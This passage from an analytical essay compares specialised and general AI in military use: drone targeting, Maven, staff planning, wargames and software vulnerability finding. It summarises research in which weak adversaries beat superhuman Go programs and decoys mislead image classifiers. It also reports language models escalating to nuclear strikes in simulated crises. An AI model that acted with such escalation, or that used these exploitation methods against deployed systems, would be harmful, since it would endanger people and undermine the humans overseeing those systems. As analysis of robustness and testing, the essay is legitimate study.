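That result is now six years old, and DARPA has since tested AI agents in a real aircraft. The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. AI agents flew it on 21 test flights from December 2022, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the programme. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during these fights, but DARPA didn't say who won.

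*A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) classes all mature AI, including systems of this sort, as narrow because it cannot apply what it has learned to a new domain without a lot of human help. The X-62A flights support this for air combat, since agents that had already learned to fly in a simulator still needed extensive engineering work before they could fight in one real aircraft.

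Close dogfights are now rare because fighters mostly fire missiles at opponents their pilots can't see. Helsing's Centaur software came closer to this kind of combat in 2025, when it flew mock fights at long range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In a real long-range fight, each side has to find the other with radar or other sensors, which the opponent can jam. The agent in 2020 had perfect information, so it didn't have to find its opponent this way.

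In all these tests, the AI replaced the pilot's skill at manoeuvring. People had already decided which aircraft was the enemy and that fighting it was right.

### Finding vehicles in imagery

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's image-recognition programs learn from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. On a new picture, the programs draw their own boxes and give each a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.8". The user chooses the lowest score that will raise an alert. If that score is set low, the programs detect more of the real vehicles but also raise more false alarms.

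Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Newer versions may well be better. Poor accuracy didn't stop NATO from buying a version of the wider system in 2025, probably because a program that finds 60% of the tanks in video nobody has time to watch is still useful.

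False alarms add to people's work. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 10,000 other objects, and a program finds 60% of the tanks but also mistakes 1% of the other objects for tanks. It raises 160 alerts, and only 60 are correct. If snow lowers the detection rate to 30% and the false alarms stay the same, only 30 of 130 alerts are correct. The program still saves a lot of work, because an analyst can check 160 alerts much faster than 10,100 objects. But a weapon that attacked every object the program flagged would hit the wrong one more often than not.

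Image recognition now also runs on the drones. CSIS reports that the distance at which Ukrainian systems recognise targets has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat. Ukraine's Hornet drones use AI for more than terminal guidance. A weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where the AI looks for Russian military vehicles and directs the drones onto them. Because nobody has marked the targets in advance, the software has to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones. The expert says that the Hornet's AI was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

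### Distribution shift, decoys and camouflage

A difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. It can lower a system's accuracy even if the system performs exactly as well as before in each separate condition. Overall accuracy is an average over conditions:

accuracy = Σ (share of cases in condition c) × (accuracy in condition c)

Suppose a program identifies 90% of vehicles on clear ground and 30% in snow. If 5% of the test images contain snow, the program scores 87% on the test. In a winter when 60% of the images contain snow, it scores 54%. The program may do even worse on a kind of vehicle absent from its training data, with accuracy too low to be useful.

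Unlike snow, an opponent can look for the conditions in which the program does worst and create them on purpose, so the accuracy that matters is closer to the worst case than to the average. Both armies in Ukraine use camouflage, inflatable tanks and false artillery positions for this reason. CSIS claims in its report's summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but in the body it lists decoys among the main obstacles and finds that they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims may be true of different decoys. For example, an inflatable tank can fool a daylight camera but still look wrong in a thermal image.

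Good decoys can cancel out the benefit of accurate guidance. Suppose there are k decoys for every real gun, the attacker can't tell them apart, and each hit reveals whether the target was real. The attacker then needs (k + 2)/2 hits on average to destroy the gun. With nine decoys that is 5.5 hits, or about seven drones if 75% of them hit. Without decoys, a pilot who hits 10–20% of the time would need between five and ten drones. The guidance still works in this example, but it guides most of the drones to decoys.

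### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go show how badly a specialised system can fail against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The game has fixed rules and no hidden information, and the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's evaluation of any position but had no access to the program's parameters.

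Their first adversary took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used. After the researchers prohibited early passes, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

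A second adversary, trained with about 14% of KataGo's training computation, led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped only a little. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

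The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a leading KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. This worked very well against the original adversary, which soon won none of 50 games. The researchers then trained the adversary further and it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, the defender and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way. The newly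 trained adversaries won often against all of them:

| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat, but none of them solved the problem. One adversary beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. The attacks also required more compute. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. A human who understands the trick can recognise all of them, but KataGo had apparently learned to avoid only the particular rings it had trained on.

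Something similar happens in other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents that had learned simple forms of poker and other games by playing themselves, and let an adversary remove some of their actions. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2-fold in a game with 50 states to 4.8-fold in one with 5,531. More training didn't help the agents recover.

These results may not apply to image-recognition programs, which may have different gaps from a program that learns Go by playing itself. The attackers also played a vast number of games against an exact copy of the program they were trying to beat. An enemy army could do this only if it captured or stole the software. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software partly for this reason, and the VGI-9's targeting doesn't activate without a PIN code. Attacks are harder without such a copy. The adversary trained against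 KataGo won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs. But people who understood the trick have beaten several programs with it, so secrecy gives less protection once the enemy understands the general idea.

### Retraining in war

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an attack takes little computation if the attack doesn't change. In their nine rounds of training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. This is encouraging for an army, because its enemy has to find the attacks. But the army learns about each attack by losing weapons or missing targets, and must then respond before the enemy changes tactics again.

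Suppose the enemy introduces a new form of camouflage every A days and retraining takes R days. If R is shorter than A, the system is up to date for a share 1 − R/A of the time. With A = 60 and R = 20, a drone that hits 75% of the time when up to date and 20% when outdated averages about 57%. If the enemy changes its camouflage every 20 days, each update arrives just as it becomes useless, and the average falls to 20%. An army could therefore gain more from halving its retraining time than from a better model. (The numbers are invented.)

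Ukrainian companies have chosen small models and small training datasets so that they can update quickly, and CSIS reports that they retrain often on new combat data. Retraining may be the quickest part of an update. Somebody first has to notice that the system is failing, then collect and label pictures of the new camouflage, and later test the new version and install it on thousands of drones. Jamming makes failures harder to notice, because the module is most useful when the pilot has lost the video, and the pilot then can't see why the drone missed unless another drone is watching.

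Changes to hardware take longer. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to meet US requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that could resist jamming.

### Would a general model be harder to fool?

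The best argument for a general model is that it could use knowledge from outside its task. It might notice that a supposed tank has left no tracks in the mud, or that a gun battery has no ammunition trucks near it. The Go experiments offer some indirect support for this. Amateurs far less skilled than KataGo beat the adversary that had beaten it, presumably because their broader understanding let them see what the adversary was doing. But the amateurs were human, and a large AI model may not have the same kind of understanding.

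There are reasons to doubt that broader knowledge makes a model harder to fool. Tseng and colleagues list large language models alongside Go programs and image classifiers as systems that fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Broad knowledge can even create new weaknesses. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI showed that a model trained on both pictures and text would identify an apple as an iPod if someone attached a paper label reading "iPod". A program trained only to recognise fruit couldn't have made this mistake, because it couldn't read. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a general model that follows written instructions may still be misled by instructions painted on a roof.

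A general model's clearer advantage is that it can adapt without retraining. An operator could tell it in a sentence that the enemy has begun to cover its trucks with straw. This would cut R from weeks to minutes if the model could act on the instruction correctly, which would need testing for each new trick.

No frontier model will fit on a module that costs $50 to $100, however, and using one over a radio link would bring back the dependence on communication that terminal guidance was meant to remove. A general model would be more useful before launch, when it could search recent footage for unfamiliar camouflage, label the images and help engineers retrain the small model. It would then complement the specialised model, and a state without general models would need more people or time to do the same work.

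### Stable goals and quick feedback

Specialised AI is best at tasks with a fixed goal and quickly known results. The clearest example is a drone following a marked vehicle. It is soon known whether the drone hit the vehicle, and Ukraine launches enough drones to learn from a very large number of attempts. An opponent can use smoke or sudden turns to make the vehicle harder to reach, but this doesn't change the goal.

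Air combat has an equally clear goal, and simulators give fast feedback. But real dogfights are very rare, so an air force might not discover a weakness like KataGo's until a war had begun.

Finding tanks in imagery is harder to automate, though it seems just as well defined, because the opponent can change what a tank looks like and people may never learn which tanks the program missed. Specialised programs can still do much of this work if people check the results and keep supplying new examples.

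Choosing what to attack is different because the opponent can change the task. Suppose an army starts to move its ammunition in civilian vans. A program trained to identify types of vehicle would still correctly label each one "civilian van", but a commander could no longer use the labels to find the vehicles carrying ammunition. Retraining the program on more pictures of vans won't help if the ammunition vans look the same as other vans. Somebody has to notice that vans are travelling at night between a railway depot and the front, and decide what to do about the ones that carry civilians.

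In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. The ground robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while the drones supported them from the air. People steered all the machines by remote control.

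## Do military planning and intelligence need general models?

Staff officers at a headquarters read reports, answer questions, compare plans and write orders. They might, for example, work out that civilian vans are carrying ammunition and decide what to do about them. A general model can attempt nearly all of this work, but specialised tools do parts of it better and are easier to test. The US military has offered general models to its whole workforce since December 2025 and reportedly used one in the war with Iran, but it has published very little about whether they improve plans or intelligence.

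### Why staff work is hard to specify

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight conditions under which machine learning can most easily take over a task. For example, the task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples and clear feedback. It shouldn't change quickly, require a detailed explanation of each decision, or depend on long chains of reasoning from background knowledge. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay finds that war rarely meets these conditions.

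Recognising a tank in a photograph meets most of these conditions, but staff work meets few of them. An intelligence officer might have to say on Monday which bridges can carry a 60-ton tank, on Tuesday why a militia has stopped using its radios, and on Wednesday whether a ceasefire offer is sincere. The officer can look up the bridges in a table. To explain the radio silence, the officer has to weigh intercepted calls, photographs and a prisoner's statement, which may contradict one another. It may never become clear whether the ceasefire offer was sincere, and the commander may decide midway through the work that keeping the militia talking matters more than defeating it.

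Past examples are also scarce. If a specialised tool needs 500 labelled examples of a question that comes up twice a week, collecting them takes nearly five years.

### One planning cycle

The US Army teaches a seven-step planning process. Suppose a brigade has orders to reopen a road to a town and bring in 240 tons of supplies.

1. **Receiving the order.** A search tool finds maps, earlier orders and reports on the area. A general model can compare the new order with the previous one and list the changes.
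2. **Analysing the mission.** A classifier marks enemy vehicles in drone video. A general model can list tasks that the order implies but doesn't state, such as clearing mines or sheltering refugees. Only the brigade's superiors can settle whether the supplies are for the townspeople or for a later attack.
3. **Developing courses of action.** An optimiser, a program that finds the best solution to a problem stated in numbers, can plan the deliveries. An eight-ton truck that makes the round trip by the northern road in four hours delivers 48 tons a day, so five trucks can deliver everything in a day. The southern road takes six hours and needs eight trucks. A general model can suggest options that nobody gave the optimiser, such as using the river.
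4. **War-gaming.** A simulation estimates losses and fuel use. A general model can play the enemy commander, or the town's mayor.
5. **Comparing the plans.** Suppose the northern plan scores 9 for speed and 4 for safety, and the southern plan 5 and 8. A spreadsheet can show that the northern plan wins if speed has more than half the weight. It can't tell the staff what the weight should be.
6. **Approval.** The commander chooses a plan or sends the staff back to work.
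7. **Writing the orders.** A general model can draft them, and a simple specialised program can check that every unit has a place, a time and enough fuel.

In military planning and intelligence, specialised tools such as optimisers work best once someone has expressed the problem in numbers. A general model can help with that step, so that an officer who can't program the optimiser can still use it. But if the model misinterprets the purpose of an order, the optimiser will produce a solution that is optimal for the wrong goal.

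Johansson and Riihonen (2025) divide the work in a similar way in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*. They asked Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, about military uses of language models and assessed its answers. They judged it well suited to summaries and reports, but doubted that language models add much to existing logistics software and thought them too slow for real-time work. When they repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot made different suggestions, which is a problem for a staff that has to justify its conclusions. Asking a model about its own uses is a weak method, and that model is now old.

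### GenAI.mil

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, launched its GenAI.mil service with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. The department intends its ChatGPT version for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials also use the service to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

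The official figures for GenAI.mil's use are hard to reconcile. In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the War Department claimed one million unique users after two months. In June the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) said that 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil, and that they had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in its first six months. If 1.5 million people had each entered one prompt a day, the total would have been 45 million a month, so most were probably occasional users. Regular use seems to have grown since then. The latest official figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

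GenAI.mil has already replaced one specialised tool, GAMECHANGER, an AI-supported search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. CDAO closed the application in June and began moving its data into GenAI.mil. CDAO claims that GAMECHANGER often cut research from months to hours and GenAI.mil cuts many tasks from months to days, but it gives no measurements for either. The general model replaced the search engine's interface but still depends on its collection of documents.

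### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System grew out of the image-recognition project and now combines imagery with intelligence reports, maps and other data. More than 100,000 people use it, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Much of the benefit may come from having the data in one place, so Maven's wide use isn't necessarily evidence in favor of general AI.

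In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that Claude, Anthropic's general model, worked within Maven and helped suggest and rank targets in Iran. Official claims cover Maven as a whole, not Claude alone. According to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, officials said that US forces used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and that it processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day. The software is clearly doing work that no staff could do by hand, but the number of pages doesn't measure how well it understands them.

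Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* relays an official's claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also repeats a report that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people checked 1,000 recommendations an hour, they could spend 72 seconds on each. The strikes on Iran averaged about 21 targets an hour, so the supply of recommendations probably didn't limit them. None of these figures shows how many targets were correct.

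### The dispute with Anthropic

A buyer of general models may also have to accept their maker's conditions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court, and by October it had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

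The order gave the military six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that officials expected it to be hard to replace quickly. This is evidence that the military depended on Claude, but not that Claude improved results in Iran. The department now has several suppliers of general models, so it could lose one and still have general AI. It would still have to test each replacement in the work that Claude used to do.

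### Chinese procurement

Outsiders learn about China's armed forces mostly from tenders, patents and research papers. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek models. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system built on DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Tenders are evidence of what an army wants to buy, but they don't show what it uses. The researchers' claim is about speed and doesn't address whether the assessments were accurate.

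### Measured results

One AI agent cut a cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and another cut a reporting process from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to the American officer whose team built them. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports both claims but gives no error rates. Errors could easily matter more than the time saved. If sorting out a wrong report takes three hours, the 18.5 minutes saved on each report are lost once the agent adds an error to about one report in ten.

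The US Air Force has published better evidence for one kind of planning. In trials in Nevada in 2025, software and human teams proposed ways to use the available aircraft and weapons against a set of threats. The Air Force reported that 97% of the plans from the best of several software products were workable, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans, which took about 19 minutes. Because the 97% is the best product's result, it probably overstates what a buyer should expect. The task was also fixed in advance, so the trials are better evidence that software can automate a bounded step than that planning needs a general model.

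In 2024, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory had OpenAI's GPT-4 models plan a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. These general models scored better overall than narrow agents trained for the game by reinforcement learning, but their plans led to more friendly casualties. Whether this counts as better performance depends on how the commander weighs those losses against the objective.

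Political wargames have produced more worrying results. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one language model run eight imaginary countries, choosing each country's actions from a fixed list over 14 turns. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to nuclear attack. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. Neither experiment included human players, so the results can't show that the models were more reckless than people would have been.

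Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with several OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' actions. A military staff that used such a model to play its enemy could therefore see much the same behavior whatever it had learned about the real enemy. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better.

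### The case for tested narrow tools

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that tests of general ability can't show that a model is fit for war. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and no test covers "generic" vehicles. Likewise, a model's score on puzzles shows little about whether it can find targets or support a commander.

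Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest of the usual four grades allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%, and the highest 0.001% to 0.01%. To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below f, a tester who sees no failures needs n trials, where

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/f

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out a 0.01% rate takes about 30,000. The trials have to resemble the real job, so trials from a large benchmark on other subjects don't count.

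Khlaaf and Myers West go too far in places. They write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, but general models often do, if unreliably. They also reject average human performance as a safety standard. That is reasonable for software that controls a weapon, but a planning tool's mistakes should be judged partly against those of the officers who would otherwise write the plan. If the Air Force's figures are right, about half of the human teams' plans were unworkable.

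In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) recommend that agencies prefer a narrow tool where one can solve the problem and the data and expertise to build it exist. They do so because narrow tools are easier to test, whereas a general model's report can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true.

They add that human review can't solve this, because a reviewer can find a mistake in an analysis only by working out the correct analysis independently, which takes as long as doing the job without the model. This is true of some staff work but not all of it. An officer can check a map reference in a minute, though noticing that a summary has left out an important report takes much longer. Even then, the staff can check a random sample. If 5% of summaries leave out something serious, an officer who compares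 20 of them with their sources has a 64% chance of finding at least one with a serious omission, and one who checks 60 has a 95% chance. Sampling estimates the error rate for one job without repeating all the work, but it doesn't protect a commander who relied on a bad summary nobody checked.

Narrow tools also have an advantage in secrecy. MeriTalk quotes a software executive's example of an AI system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records. If someone asked the system which units will soon have difficulties, its answer could be more sensitive than any of the records it drew on. A tool with access only to maintenance records is less likely to reveal so much.

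*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the US military needs a model that is tested and fit for the task, which need not be the best frontier model. A general model that passed the right tests would also meet that standard. The article also notes that certification can take more than a year, by which time newer general models may be well ahead of the certified one.

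The department may not have the people to do such testing. Congress's auditors found that the responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO: Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs*. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

### Tasks without a training set

The best argument for general models is that many staff questions are new. If a militia has just stopped using its radios, for example, no army has 500 labelled examples of that behaviour to train a narrow model on. Relins and Birks accept that a narrow tool will often be impractical because the data are unavailable, the task is too novel or the cost is too high, and they ask agencies to document such cases. They would still pause operational use of general models in policing until there is evidence of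 how the models behave in that work. An army at war is less able to wait, because its commander must answer the question with or without the model.

Lindsay recalls a related problem from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme because he thought nobody could write reliable software for an attack whose details the enemy could change on the day. Parnas wrote that ordinary military software became reliable because programmers could fix it in the field, and some flew to ships by helicopter to do so. A general model makes some of these repairs easier, since an officer can change what it does with a new instruction, but the officer then also has to test the change.

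A general model can be tested even when training data is lacking. A staff could give it 300 old intelligence questions whose answers later became known and count its mistakes. The questions would have to be unpublished, because the model's training data may include accounts of famous ones. The test would give an error rate for that kind of question, though the staff may face other kinds in the next war.

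Without general models, a staff could still use its optimisers, classifiers and search tools. But it would need more officers to answer unusual questions, or have to leave more of those questions unanswered.

### Prediction and judgement

Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argue that AI makes human judgement and good data more valuable. They say a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about which outcomes are better, and an action. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which here means filling in any missing information, such as the label for a picture or the translation of a message. When something gets cheaper, demand rises for the things used with it. In Lindsay's example, cheaper bread means a bigger market for butter and jam. Cheaper prediction likewise increases demand for data and judgement.

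A small calculation shows why this might hold. Let p be the probability that a van carries ammunition, B the benefit of destroying an ammunition van and C the harm of hitting a civilian one. A strike is worthwhile only if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(B + C)

Better prediction can make a commander's judgement matter more. Suppose two commanders are deciding whether to strike vans that may be carrying ammunition. One thinks striking the wrong van does four times as much harm as striking the right one does good, and so should strike only if the chance of ammunition is above 80%. The other thinks the harm is 19 times the benefit, and so should wait for 95%. If the best available estimate for each van is 30%, neither strikes, and their disagreement makes no difference. Once software can identify vans that have a 90% chance of carrying ammunition, the first commander strikes and the second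 doesn't.

Israel used a specialised program called Lavender in Gaza to rate how likely residents were to belong to a militant group. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the army checked a sample of its results, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved its use in choosing targets. They also said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, about 3,700 of whom would have been errors at that rate. The army disputed their account. If the officers were right, the army had measured the program's error rate, as advocates of narrow tools ask, and still had to decide whether that rate was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West add that Israeli forces also used general models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, so mistakes in one system could cause mistakes in another.

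Military planning and intelligence depend on data as much as on judgement. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that the Defense Logistics Agency wants to predict shortages of parts that can take two to five years to obtain, but first has to reconcile inconsistent records. The Pentagon's AI chief said the Iran war had shown that the department needs a better view of its own munitions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven*. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that a preliminary US inquiry blamed outdated target data for a missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. It isn't clear whether AI played a part, but a better model using the same data could have made the same mistake.

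Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to take over most fully where data are good and goals are clear, as in some administration and logistics. They expect people and machines to share intelligence and planning work, because the data may be good but the judgements are hard. Writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, Lindsay also called judgement a human task and artificial general intelligence science fiction. This part of the argument has held up less well, because a general model that has read a commander's past orders can predict what the commander would choose, making routine judgement a prediction task. This works less well for a choice the commander has never faced, such as whether to hit a van that may be carrying both ammunition and a family.

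## Can specialised tools match frontier models at finding software flaws?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. In tests from 2026, small, cheap AI models recognised some important vulnerabilities when given the code that contained them, although many of the models also raised false alarms. The best frontier model was far better at building exploits against well-defended software. Almost all the small models were also general-purpose, so their successes are evidence that a state could rely on cheaper general AI, but only weak evidence that it could do without general AI.

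### Five stages of the work

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort divides the work into five stages. He founded AISLE, a company that has used AI to find flaws in open-source software since mid-2025.

1. Scanning: going through a program's source code, which may fill hundreds of thousands of files, to pick out the parts worth examining.
2. Detection: seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code.
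3. Triage: separating real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious they are.
4. Patching: fixing the flaw without breaking the program.
5. Exploit construction: turning the flaw into a working attack.

A defender mainly needs the first four stages. An attacker can skip patching but needs an exploit.

Computers are much better at confirming some software flaws than others. AddressSanitizer, a tool that monitors how a program uses memory, reports an error as soon as the program reads or writes where it shouldn't. If a model produces an input that triggers this error, that proves the flaw exists. If an online shop shows customers one another's orders, a tool can prove that this is a flaw only after someone has specified who may see what.

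### Two DARPA contests

Before language models, automated searches for software flaws relied mostly on two techniques. One was fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Fuzzing works badly when random inputs seldom reach the flaw. For example, suppose a program runs the flawed code only if a 32-bit input equals one particular value. Random guessing would need an average of 2³² tries (about 4.3 billion) to find that value, which would take about five days at 10,000 tries a second.

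The other technique, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown, records the conditions along a path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them. This gets past the 32-bit check almost at once, but the number of paths can double at every branch, so 30 branches can produce more than a billion.

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked and defended the same set of programs without human help. The programs ran on an operating system that DARPA had simplified for the contest. In each round, a machine's score for a program was

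availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed or broke the program. Security was 2 if no opponent had broken in and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents whose copies of the program the machine had broken into. A patch that stopped every attack but halved the program's availability therefore gained nothing.

Mayhem, a machine from ForAllSecure, won by combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. It then competed against 14 human teams in a hacking contest and finished last.

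DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 with seven finalists, as many as its 2016 contest. This time the machines worked on real open-source software in C and Java, in which DARPA had planted flaws, and a patch could earn three times as many points as a discovery. Together the finalists found 54 planted flaws, at least three-quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. No comparable figure exists for 2016, when each machine ran on its own cluster of roughly 1,000 processor cores.

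The finalists in DARPA's 2025 contest combined general language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. A language model can write a patch in a program's source code, while the machines of 2016 altered compiled programs. The contest is good evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show how much the language models added, because DARPA didn't run the conventional tools alone on the same tasks.

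### Anthropic's claims for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and restricted access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and reports a significant improvement in simulated network attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

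Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos to have these skills, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a state could not easily get the same skills by commissioning a specialised cyber system without developing general AI. But the claim comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and it doesn't rule out that the training data contained a lot of security material.

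Mythos also had a scaffold. It first ranked the files in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and wrote a report. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Spotting that flaw requires noticing a missing check and recognising that two seemingly contradictory comparisons can both be true when a number overflows. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

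Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

### Small models with the right code

The dispute that followed mixed up three comparisons: a small model against a large one, a security-trained model against an ordinary one, and a model in a scaffold against the same model on its own. AISLE's first test mainly compared models by size. Fort extracted the relevant functions from the code behind two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave them to eight cheaper models.

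The FreeBSD flaw is simple. The operating system copies data from the network into a fixed space without checking that it fits. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (words or parts of words). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, while another model recovered part of it and one classified the code as secure.

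The prompts helped the models a lot by including the right function, often with hints such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number wraps around. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would perform in an unaided search.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the patched FreeBSD code. Fort repeated the test with seven models, and six of them reported a nonexistent flaw in the patched code at least once. In total, the models wrongly classified the patched code as vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. Three of the models gave the same answer in every run, whether or not the code contained the flaw, so their correct answers on the original code are very little evidence that they can detect it.

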